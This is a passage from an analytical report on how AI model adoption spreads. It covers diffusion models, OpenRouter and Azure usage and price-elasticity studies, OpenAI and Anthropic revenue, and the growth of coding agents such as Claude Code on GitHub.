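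Users don't always switch so completely to a newer model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was still the most used Gemini model after several versions of Gemini 2.5 had come out, although its share of Gemini use fell below half within about a month. Consumers often don't choose which model they use, either. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, the speed of the change reflected the company's decision more than users' preferences.

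Researchers also use models of successive generations to study when to release a product. Mahajan and Muller (1996), in *Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations*, studied IBM's mainframe computers and concluded that a firm should launch a new generation either as soon as it is ready or much later, when the old one has matured. A firm may therefore have a commercial reason to delay a finished product. Their reasoning concerns a firm replacing its own product, so it is of little use to a developer that fears a rival will launch first.

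### Why both families fit the same curve

A threshold model also produces an S-curve if the benefit rises steadily. Adoption is then F = Φ(a + bt), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a sets the starting level and b the pace of improvement. A logistic curve with the right speed stays within one percentage point of this curve throughout. A survey with sampling error of one or two points can't distinguish the two curves, so a good logistic fit doesn't show that people are copying each other.

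Young proposed a test that distinguishes better between models. In any contagion model, however much people differ, the speed of adoption divided by F(1 − F) must keep falling, where F is now the share of the whole population that has adopted. In Bass's equation, for example, this ratio is q + p/F if everyone eventually adopts. Contagion alone therefore can't make adoption speed up after half the population has adopted, although threshold and learning models allow it to.

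The results of one survey of AI use seem to fail the test for contagion. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) asked students at an American liberal arts college when they had first used generative AI for academic work. Their answers imply that adoption rose from 37 per cent in autumn 2023 to 57 per cent in spring 2024 and 83 per cent in autumn 2024. The last rise was the largest, at 26 points, although more than half of the students had already adopted the technology. Better models could have caused this, but so could new college rules or cheaper access.

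The evidence isn't strong, because students had to remember when they started. Those who began over the summer probably answered autumn, so the autumn figure may cover about twice as many months as the spring one. Adoption per month may therefore have slowed.

### Estimating the ceiling too early

Early in a technology's spread, almost nobody has adopted it, so 1 − F is close to 1 whatever the ceiling, M. The data therefore contain little information about the ceiling until growth slows, and even then the slowdown may be temporary. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. In realistic simulations, the standard method could underestimate M by 20 per cent and overestimate q by 30 per cent.

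These estimates also change as adoption continues. Across twelve innovations, a 10 per cent rise in the number of adopters was associated with a rise of about 5 per cent in the estimated M and a fall of 10 per cent in q. Making the model more flexible made the problem worse. There is no simple correction, because *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimates can change in the opposite direction when the curve has a different skew.

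The eight quarterly figures on American adults' use of generative AI from Bick and colleagues show how wide the range of possible ceilings is. Logistic curves with ceilings of 75 and 100 per cent both fit them well:

| Assumed ceiling | Typical error, 2024–26 | Forecast for mid-2028 | Forecast for mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.8 points | 70% | 74% |
| 100% | 0.6 points | 78% | 88% |

Both errors are about as large as sampling alone would produce. A straight line fits as well as the better curve and, if extended, would reach 100 per cent in mid-2030.

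Commentators have announced plateaus that did not last. Ramp's index showed 41 per cent of businesses paying for AI in May 2025, when Tech.co's *New Research Reveals Corporate AI Adoption May Be Leveling Off* appeared. That November, the investment firm Apollo's *AI adoption rates starting to flatten out across all firm sizes* (2025) presented Ramp's index and the Census Bureau's survey as evidence of a slowdown. The index reached 46.6 per cent by January 2026, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026), and 56.8 per cent by October 2026, though a change in Ramp's method may explain part of the later rise.

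Even a real plateau may not last if conditions change. In Young's model, each person adopts only after a certain share of the population has done so. If these required shares average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, about 16 per cent of people adopt without waiting for anyone. Others follow, and adoption stops at 50 per cent. If a better product lowers everyone's requirement by five points, adoption settles at 67 per cent, because each new group of users persuades others. A small gain in capability can therefore greatly increase adoption in a market that seemed saturated.

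### Fits to AI use

Few researchers have fitted these equations to AI. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) lists only a handful of quantitative studies. One uses a contagion model to describe how AI and other digital technologies spread among more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Another applies the Bass model to AI patents, which measure invention more than use.

In 2025, when nearly 40 per cent of businesses in Ramp's data were paying for AI, Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to the data that projected about 80 per cent by 2028. It called the fit naive and warned that Ramp's customers may be early adopters. If adoption followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent and reached 80 per cent during 2028, it would have been between 56 and 63 per cent in October 2026. Ramp's actual figure was near the bottom of that range, but the comparison is only rough because Epoch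 AI had adjusted the data for the mix of industries.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to nine years of McKinsey's surveys of firms and got a speed of 0.25, at which adoption would take almost 18 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. The fit was loose, explaining 70 per cent of the variation. Job advertisements that mention AI gave a speed of 0.13 and a midpoint in 2030, but the curve fitted poorly, and these advertisements measure demand for workers with AI skills rather than adoption itself.

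For AI agents, the paper used a speed of 0.85, or about five years from 10 to 90 per cent adoption. The stated reason was that this falls between the McKinsey result and a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 40 per cent of business applications would include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 per cent in 2025. A rise that large in one year would imply a speed of about 2.5, ten times the McKinsey figure. A range that wide hardly limits the choice, so the five-year figure is an assumption.

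A single curve also has a fixed ceiling, even as the technology improves. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that this puts the ceiling too low, because each wave of new capability raises it. It instead adds three logistic curves, one for older machine learning (with a ceiling of 4 on a ten-point scale), one for generative and agentic AI (3.5), and one for autonomous AI (2.5). The three ceilings add up to ten, so the model still fixes the final level in advance.

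Changes in measurement can also distort a fitted curve. The Census Bureau broadened its question about AI in November 2025, so a curve fitted to its figures from before and after the change would show the effect of the broader question as a burst of adoption.

The standard models also assume that adopters never quit. Hall and Khan say this is usually true, because people have already paid most of the cost of a new technology by the time they use it. But someone who drops a chatbot loses little. In the college survey, 6 per cent of students had used AI for academic work in an earlier semester and no longer did.

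A more capable AI model can also raise adoption by making users less likely to quit. If 30 per cent of non-users start each year and 10 per cent of users stop, the share of the population using AI settles at 75 per cent. Halving the rate of quitting would raise that share to 86 per cent, even if non-users were no more likely to start.

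## How buyers respond to better models, lower prices and rival developers

A newly launched model may soon handle 100 billion tokens a day but add much less than that to total AI use. Some of those tokens are for tasks that people had not previously given to a language model. Others come from customers who upgraded from one of the developer's older models or switched from a rival.

Suppose a developer's new model handles 100 billion tokens a day, while use of its older model falls by 60 billion and use of rival models falls by 15 billion. Total use has risen by 25 billion tokens a day, but the developer has gained 40 billion because it took 15 billion from its rivals. The 25 billion measures how far the launch sped up adoption, and the 40 billion measures how much business it brought the developer. A better model can therefore be profitable even if it brings in no new AI users.

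### Records from OpenRouter and Azure

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) looked for all three effects in the market for API access. They copied daily token counts and prices from the public pages of OpenRouter, which had listed more than 650 models by December 2025. They also had Microsoft Azure records of which models each business customer used between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and a third worked partly at Amazon, both of which sell access to models. A 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses only the OpenRouter data and reports the same fall in prices and frequent changes of leader.

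Neither set of records includes people who chat with an app such as ChatGPT. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and programming makes up nearly half of their recent use. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, but in this period Azure sold few closed models other than OpenAI's.

The researchers studied six launches on OpenRouter. For each, they plotted daily use of the new model and of the five most popular existing models, from 20 days before the launch to 20 days after. If use of an existing model fell just as use of the new one rose, customers had probably switched. The method can mislead if something else affected use in the same weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter.

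### What six launches did to existing models

| New model | Type | Effect on existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Frontier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly as much use as the new model gained |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Frontier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost a similar amount but kept substantial use |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Frontier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model stopped growing, with no sudden drop |
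| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fast and cheap | No visible loss |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fast and cheap | Little or no visible loss |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fast and cheap | No visible loss |

The two Claude launches mainly led people who already paid for Anthropic's best coding model to upgrade to the next one, and use of GPT-4o and Gemini hardly changed. The Azure records show a similar pattern for OpenAI. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the share of firms using each of the two most popular existing models immediately fell.

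The three cheap models appear to have brought in new use, although none was the most capable model of its time. Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released in August 2025, gained a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week. It was free in Roo Code, a popular coding app, so free access accounted for much of its success.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of three of these launches, found that OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens a day between January and April 2025. Spending, calculated at April's prices for the whole period, rose from about $85,000 to just over $200,000 a day. Traffic grew about fivefold while spending grew less than 2.5-fold, so the growth in traffic must have come largely from cheap or free models.

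Such fast growth also makes losses to rivals hard to see. A model whose daily use stayed the same from January to April would have lost four-fifths of its share of OpenRouter's traffic, but a chart of its use would show no decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have won customers who would otherwise have gone to Claude or DeepSeek, without causing a visible drop in the use of either.

Some of the use that looks new may also have moved from other services. If a firm that bought tokens directly from OpenAI opened an OpenRouter account to try Gemini, its traffic would look new on OpenRouter even though OpenAI had lost a customer. Fradkin's method assumes that launches don't draw people to OpenRouter, which is doubtful for a model that is free in a popular app.

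Only one major launch in 2025, that of Grok Code Fast 1, coincided with a clear jump in OpenRouter's total traffic. The effects of the others are hard to distinguish from the steady upward trend. This is evidence against the idea that each new frontier model causes its own burst of adoption, but many improvements together could still have produced the trend.

### The price of a fixed level of capability

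The lowest price of a model that scores as well as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. At a steady pace, the price would have halved roughly every two and a half months. By comparison, deregulation made long-distance phone calls about 90 per cent cheaper over 15 years, and the cost of computing fell about a hundredfold per decade, according to passages from the journal version quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. According to the same passages, AI prices fell because smaller models now reach the same scores, hardware and software run them more efficiently, and developers compete harder.

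The thousandfold figure describes the price of the cheapest model with a given test score, and that model may be less useful in practice than the original. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), TSE's interview with the economist Alex Smolin, says prices for GPT-4-class models fell more slowly, by around 90 per cent in the first 16 months. At that pace, the price would fall about thirtyfold in two years.

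Most OpenRouter customers used the fall in prices to buy better models. Throughout 2025 they paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. The median token came from a model with a capability score of 0.30 at the start of the year and 0.44 in December. GPT-4 scores 0.24 on this scale. The score combines eight tests, including IFBench, so it partly reflects instruction-following.

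Developers of closed models seldom change a model's price after launch. In an average week of 2025, prices changed for 0.9 per cent of closed-model use, compared with 10.5 per cent of open-weight model use. Developers of closed models usually make capability cheaper by releasing a new model, either a better one at the old price or a smaller one at a lower price.

### Why most use is below the frontier

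In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but about 90 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less. The gap was smaller for programming, where the models used had an average score of 0.51, than for trivia (0.37) or translation (0.32).

Better models also cost more. Each extra point on a 100-point version of the scale went with a price about 3.9 per cent higher, so a model that scored ten points higher cost nearly 50 per cent more. A translation agency whose customers are already satisfied has little reason to pay more for a better model. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher in search results, but only 17 cents for translation.

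Buyers who want new models don't always pay high prices for them. Legal users moved to new models quickly but paid only 16 cents per million input tokens, so a cheap new model could matter more to them than an expensive one at the top of the rankings.

### How much more customers buy when prices fall

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price changes by 1 per cent. It is negative, because people buy less when prices rise, but economists often leave out the minus sign. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, then

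new quantity / old quantity = (new price / old price)^(−ε)

With an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price multiplies the number of tokens bought by 2^1.1, or about 2.14. Each token costs half as much, so spending rises by about 7%. If the elasticity is 1, spending stays the same, and if it is lower, a price cut reduces spending.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11 by comparing hosts, the companies that run a model on their own computers and sell access to it. Many hosts offer the same open-weight model at different prices. To hold model quality constant, the researchers compared hosts of the same model on the same day. They also adjusted for each host's usual popularity. When they did not adjust for differences between models, their estimate was only 0.55, because better models cost more and also attract more use.

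The estimate doesn't apply to the whole market. Suppose five hosts each serve 20 billion tokens a day of one model, and one of them halves its price. With an elasticity of 1.1, its traffic rises to about 43 billion tokens. But if all the extra traffic comes from the other four hosts, total use is still 100 billion. Customers can easily change hosts because they get the same model from each one, and OpenRouter's software often sends their requests to a cheaper host automatically. If every host cut its price at once, none would gain customers from the others, so use would rise by less than the estimate implies.

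The elasticity estimate of 1.1 measures how customers respond to price changes from day to day, so it doesn't apply to the long run. A hospital won't redesign how it handles records because tokens are cheaper for a day, but it may if they stay cheap for two years. The long-run elasticity of the whole market could be higher or lower. Even the short-run estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

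Two other studies of OpenRouter found lower elasticities. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, used data from August 2025 to February 2026. Because prices of individual models barely changed, Lisk combined each developer's models into flagship, balanced and cheap groups and studied each group's average price. The elasticity was 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the market. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) compared models directly and found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use.

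| Study | What it compared | Elasticity | Tokens if price halves | Spending if price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | 0.05–0.07 | × 1.04 | × 0.52 |
| Lisk | Groups of one developer's models | 0.78 | × 1.72 | × 0.86 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | 1.1 | × 2.14 | × 1.07 |

The estimate in the first row is the least useful for predicting the effect of a price cut, because it doesn't adjust for quality. All three estimates come from a period when OpenRouter's yearly traffic grew about tenfold while the average price per token barely changed, so short-run responses to price explain little of that growth. It probably came more from increases in what a dollar's worth of tokens could do, and from more people finding uses for them.

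### How often customers switch

A model's lead on OpenRouter usually lasts only a few months. The ten most used models of December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of all tokens, and none had existed in February. Developers also overtook each other. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent early in the year, Google's passed 40 per cent by mid-year, and xAI's grew quickly after August.

Anthropic's customers moved from one Claude model to the next, which kept the company in the lead among programmers until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the top model, and Claude 4 Sonnet then replaced Claude 3.7.

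Although the rankings of models changed, at least three-quarters of Azure's AI customers relied almost entirely on one model in mid-2025. Slightly more than half used a single model in a given month, and most of the others put over 90 per cent of their use into one. Demirer and colleagues think most firms with several models were just trying out the ones they used less.

Firms that send most of their requests to one model aren't necessarily loyal to its developer. A firm can send 95 per cent of its requests to one model in March and 95 per cent to another in September. Azure's records also exclude whatever its customers bought elsewhere, including Claude, which Azure did not yet sell. A firm that split its work evenly between OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore look like a customer of OpenAI alone.

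### Why cheap open-weight models have not won most of the market

Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores. Even so, Demirer and colleagues put the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens at about 25 per cent in both January and December 2025. They write in their summary that the share stayed below 30 per cent, but their weekly figures peak at 45 per cent in August. Lisk found an average share of 25 per cent over the following six months.

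Open-weight models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. If they supply 25 per cent of tokens at a tenth of the price of other models, they account for about 3 per cent of spending.

One explanation is that tests miss qualities customers care about, such as reliability on long tasks. Customers may also worry about privacy and support, or trust a familiar brand. The price difference matters most to people whose work is worth little per token. In Smolin's model of the market, these customers choose a cheap open-weight model, while those with more valuable work keep paying for the best. A closed developer's best response is then to cut prices for customers in the middle, who are the most likely to leave.

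Lisk's results fit this division. When one group of models became 10 per cent more expensive, use of a typical competing group rose by about 1.3 per cent if both groups were open-weight or both were closed, but by less than 0.1 per cent if one was open-weight and the other closed. In the short run, then, a closed developer faces stronger competition from another closed developer than from a much cheaper open-weight rival.

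### Early users who stay

Some customers keep using a model after better ones have come out. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter users by the month they first used a model and counted how many kept using it. About 40 per cent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later. People who started later left much faster.

The researchers argue that a new model is sometimes the first to do a valuable job well enough. Customers who need that job done then build their software around the model and have little reason to switch, which the researchers call the "Glass Slipper" effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no such group of loyal users, and the researchers think this is because neither model offered anything new enough.

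All five researchers worked for OpenRouter or the venture capital firm a16z, so the two companies in effect paid for the study. OpenRouter takes a fee on what its customers spend, and a16z invests in technology companies, so both benefit if people believe that AI products can keep their customers. The researchers' figures also vary between publications. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) gives almost 35 per cent for the Gemini group after five months and roughly 40 per cent for the Claude group after four.

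The pattern has simpler explanations too. People who try a model in its first month may be professional developers who use AI constantly, while later users may only be curious. Later users also had a shorter wait before newer models became available. The study counted anyone who came back in a given month as a user, whether they sent one request or a million.

However, the study may understate how well developers keep their customers. It would count a programmer who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet as a user the older model lost, even though the programmer was still an Anthropic customer.

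A model can also expand the market without keeping many of its users. Gemini 2.0 Flash kept few of its early users, yet its launch seems to have added more new use than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did. A cheap model can process a huge number of tokens for customers who would readily switch to another.

### Quality and distribution in the consumer market

Consumers mostly use free products and rarely choose a model by name, so distribution matters more to them. But it doesn't decide the market alone. Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's models and builds Copilot into Windows and Office. Yet Copilot did not overtake ChatGPT, which held most of the market until mid-2026, as Hale reported. Many people must therefore have sought out ChatGPT.

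Gemini has since taken share from ChatGPT, though its gains are harder to interpret. Google's models improved, but Google also controls Android and the world's most popular search engine. Either the better models or Google's control of those products could explain why more people chose Gemini.

Meta puts its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where it can reach people who have never looked for a chatbot. But someone who taps it once while searching for a friend may count as a monthly user, so Meta AI could have many monthly users who hardly use it.

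High capability evidently doesn't bring in consumers by itself. Anthropic's models are among the most capable, but an analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* said that Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

Free distribution can also change who uses a model. For most of 2025, programming often made up more than 80 per cent of xAI model use on OpenRouter. In late November, the share of role-play and other uses rose just as some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free. Aubakirova and colleagues think the free access brought in many non-developers.

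### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have grown fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Annualised revenue takes revenue from a recent period, often a month, and projects it over a full year. For a fast-growing company, it is far higher than actual revenue for the year. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its actual revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, citing Bloomberg.

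By this measure, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026. Its annualised revenue reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI's was $50 billion in October (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). But the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. OpenAI would record only $80 on some of its partner sales.

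A $70 billion figure for OpenAI, widely reported in September, was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method. It would put OpenAI slightly ahead of where Anthropic was in July. But Wallstreetcn reports that investors who tried to convert the figures concluded they didn't have enough information, so it is unclear which company sold more.

Anthropic gets most of its revenue from a small number of large customers. According to the research firm Sacra, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 brought in 74 per cent of its revenue in the year to September 2026. They spent about $2.2 million each on average, while roughly 40 million smaller customers spent about $230 each.

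Most of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. Sacra puts its net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, which normally means that customers from a year earlier, including those who left, now spend nine times as much in total. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 grew 13-fold, to $33.2 billion. If the two figures cover similar periods, existing customers account for about two-thirds of that revenue.

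### What a lead in capability is worth

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 suggests that a developer's revenue grows more slowly when its lead weakens. Its revenue grew by about 45 per cent that quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

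Anthropic's growth may also have slowed for other reasons. Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and by June many businesses were worried about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling this "the most fair criticism of AI so far". If weaker models were the cause, they slowed Anthropic's growth but did not reduce its sales. A stronger model did not guarantee growth for OpenAI, whose annualised revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November (Pritchard, *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

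The value of a lead depends heavily on how many customers stay after rivals catch up. In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a model four months before rivals can match it and earns an extra $100 million a month until they do. If all the extra customers then leave, the developer gains $400 million from releasing first. If customers worth 40 per cent of the extra revenue stay for the remaining eight months of the year, it gains $720 million. The 40 per cent is optimistic, since it comes from the two most loyal groups in Aubakirova and colleagues' study, which counted people rather than revenue.

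Revenue also overstates what the developer keeps. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in that quarter, and AP reports that the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure.

Having the best model helps a developer most with programmers and other heavy business users, who pay for better models and switch to them within weeks. A single model usually keeps its lead for a few months, but a developer can extend that lead by releasing a successor before its customers switch to a rival. For translation and other simple work, a lower price helps a developer more than having one of the most capable models. Consumers may choose a product that is free and already on their phones even if its model is several months behind.

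## Coding agents as a test case

If better models speed up adoption, the effect should be easiest to see in programming. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex often leave their names in a project's public record. Programmers can run an agent's code and find out within minutes whether it works. AI companies also announce new models on known dates, so researchers can check whether use rose soon afterwards. Programmers are among the heaviest buyers of tokens, so the commercial stakes are high too.

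Much of the public record is on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They save their work in sets of changes called commits, and propose changes to a project through pull requests, which someone can review before accepting. Claude Code signs its commits as a co-author unless the user turns this off. OpenAI's Codex doesn't sign commits, but it normally works in separate branches of a project, and the branch names begin with "codex/". Many projects also contain a file of instructions for agents, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.

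### Adoption across GitHub projects

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects for traces of 63 agents. Every project had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. They checked samples of about 400 each of files, commits and pull requests by hand, and only around 1 per cent were clear mistakes.

By 21 February 2026, 12.08 per cent of the projects had instruction or settings files for agents, or had told GitHub to leave such files out of the public copy. Another 12,951 projects had no such files but had commits or pull requests by agents, bringing the total to 22.20 per cent. The researchers' higher estimate is 28.66 per cent. Only 61 per cent of the projects with agent files had visible agent commits, and the higher estimate assumes that commits are just as hard to detect in projects without the files, which would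 raise the 12,951 to about 21,220.

An earlier version of the study, with data from the autumn of 2025, put the range at 15.85 to 22.60 per cent. The lower estimate rose by about six points over the winter, or less than two points a month. When the team repeated the search in early April 2026, the lower estimate had risen by another four points in six weeks.

Better detection may explain some of the difference between versions, because the researchers kept adding rules for new agents. But they also dated the first trace of an agent in each project, using the same rules for the whole period. By that measure, adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and again in mid-May, when Codex and several other agents came out. It slowed from September to December, then rose sharply at the start of 2026. Robbes and colleagues say the rise fits the improved capabilities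 of models released in late 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Agents are far more common in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), by the same team, found traces of agents in 72 to 76 per cent of 12,794 projects created after the end of August 2025. Adopting an agent may be easier in a new project because there are no established routines to change. However, the sample probably favours projects with agents, because an agent helps a project reach 5,000 lines and 100 commits within a few months. Many of the projects were also tools for AI agents, so their creators were unusually keen on the technology.

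The true share could still be higher. In the new projects, the median commit that seemed entirely human added 29 lines of code, compared with 10 in the older projects. Robbes and colleagues think it implausible that people suddenly started writing so much more code per commit, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without being credited.

A project can count as an adopter while hardly using agents. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) studied 2,361 popular projects that had pull requests from Copilot, Codex or Claude Code between May and July 2025. The median project had one or two agent pull requests in those three months. Small projects, with up to five contributors, averaged 50, because a few of them used agents very heavily. In 70 per cent of all the projects, fewer than a fifth of the contributors were involved in agents' pull requests.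 These data predate the winter acceleration.

### Claude Code's growth

Counts of Claude Code's output have risen more steeply than the number of projects. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* presents figures on public commits by the software developer Paul Kinlan. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts public pull requests that carry an agent's mark. Claw Times (2026) relays figures from the technology news site The Information for all agents combined.

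| Measure | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code commits per week | 180,000 (late September 2025) | 2.6 million (mid-March 2026) | × 14 |
| Claude Code pull requests per week | 7,700 (September 2025) | 18,800 (December 2025) | × 2.4 |
| Claude Code pull requests per week | 18,800 (December 2025) | about 480,000 (average, May to August 2026) | × 26 |
| Claude Code pull requests per week | about 480,000 (average, May to August 2026) | 1.9 million (late November 2026) | × 4 |
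| All agents' pull requests per month | 4 million (September 2025) | 17 million (March 2026) | × 4 |

The number of pull requests from Claude Code doubled about every ten weeks in the autumn of 2025, about every six weeks from December to the middle of 2026, and about every ten weeks after that.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February. Only Opus 4.5 came early enough to have started the acceleration. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Claude Code was already writing 4 per cent of public commits on the day Opus 4.6 came out. The two February models may have helped sustain the growth.

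O'Laughlin and colleagues also forecast that Claude Code would write more than 20 per cent of daily commits by the end of 2026. That now looks much too high for commits that carry its name. In late November, Amplifying counted 3.8 million such commits a week. That is less than 7 per cent of even the 57.8 million public commits Kinlan counted in one week of March.

Agents' share of pull requests has grown faster. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub found that agents wrote the first draft of 17 per cent of pull requests in March and more than 40 per cent in September. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times the March figure. These numbers imply that all other pull requests nearly doubled, from about 90 million to about 160 million. Agents that GitHub didn't recognise may have written some of those as well.

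### Other explanations for the winter acceleration

Changes to Claude Code could make its growth look more sudden than it was. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) notes that pull requests weren't part of Claude Code's workflow until 29 September 2025. Some of the later growth in pull requests must come from existing users starting to use the new feature. But the feature can't explain the fourteenfold rise in commits, because Claude Code had already been signing commits for months.

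Changes in labelling can also create a false surge. According to Amplifying, Cursor, a rival coding tool, signed almost no commits before February 2026 but about a million a month that spring, after it changed how it credits its agent. Claude Code, by contrast, signed by default both before and after the winter. Anthropic's own figures, which don't depend on labels, also show rapid growth. Amplifying reports that in February 2026 the company said Claude Code's weekly users had doubled since 1 January and business subscriptions had quadrupled. Claude Code's annualised revenue had more than doubled, to over $2.5 billion.

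Price is harder to rule out. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.5, a third of the price of Opus 4.1. Programmers may have switched to agents because the best model had become affordable, and few might have switched for a better model at the old price. But many Claude Code users pay a flat subscription, so token prices affect them only through usage limits. AI World also reports that the share of code written by agents kept growing after AI companies cut their token subsidies around April 2026.

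The Christmas holidays may explain why adoption took off about five weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, since programmers had free time to try an agent on their own projects. Claude Code's public pull requests fall by only about 10 per cent at weekends, according to Amplifying, so many of them probably come from hobby projects or from agents running unattended. A burst of holiday experiments should have faded by February, but Claude Code's output kept growing quickly into the summer.

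Publicity, such as SemiAnalysis's article, must have played a part. Its effect is hard to separate from that of capability, because people write about a tool when it impresses them. A programmer may install Claude Code because of such an article, but the article might not exist if the model had been worse.

### Whether rival tools rose too

A better Claude model should increase adoption of Claude Code more than adoption of its rivals, while holidays and general excitement about agents should increase adoption of all of them. Robbes and colleagues found some evidence of both effects. Adoption of Claude Code accelerated at the start of 2026, as did adoption of Codex when they included projects with an AGENTS.md file, which Codex introduced. Cursor adoption also accelerated, but adoption of GitHub's Copilot grew at a steady pace.

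Opus 4.5 can't explain the rise of Codex, which runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also released stronger coding models that winter, so improvements at both companies could have caused the two increases. Cursor lets users choose Anthropic's models, so Opus 4.5 could have helped it directly.

Claude Code still grew faster than its competitors. In February 2026, Copilot was the most widely adopted agent in the older projects. By early April, Robbes and colleagues found Claude Code in 16,897 of those projects, about 6 per cent more than Copilot. Claude Code must have grown by more than 20 per cent in six weeks, while Copilot grew by about 15 per cent. Amplifying's figures show a similar difference for Codex, whose weekly pull requests rose from 82,000 in September 2025 to around 145,000 in the spring.

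Amplifying's index is less reliable for some other agents. It shows pull requests from Google's Jules dropping from about 6,000 a day in the summer to nine a week in November, which is almost certainly a counting error.

Young's test for contagion also suggests that something new happened that winter. Let F be the share of older projects that had adopted agents. Between the winter and the spring of 2026, F(1 − F) rose by about a fifth, but the speed of adoption in those projects rose by well over half. The ratio of speed to F(1 − F) therefore rose, which imitation alone can't explain. The test doesn't show what the other cause was, and a price cut or a holiday could produce the same result.

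Better models remain the most likely cause of a large part of the acceleration. They explain why it lasted and why it was strongest for Claude Code, but the effect of Opus 4.5's quality can't be separated from the effect of its lower price.

### What programmers believed about their speed

Adoption depends on how useful people think a tool is, and they can be wrong. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials of whether AI makes programmers faster (METR, 2026). The first took place between February and June 2025 and used models much weaker than today's. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

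Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Robbes and colleagues note that the programmers nevertheless believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

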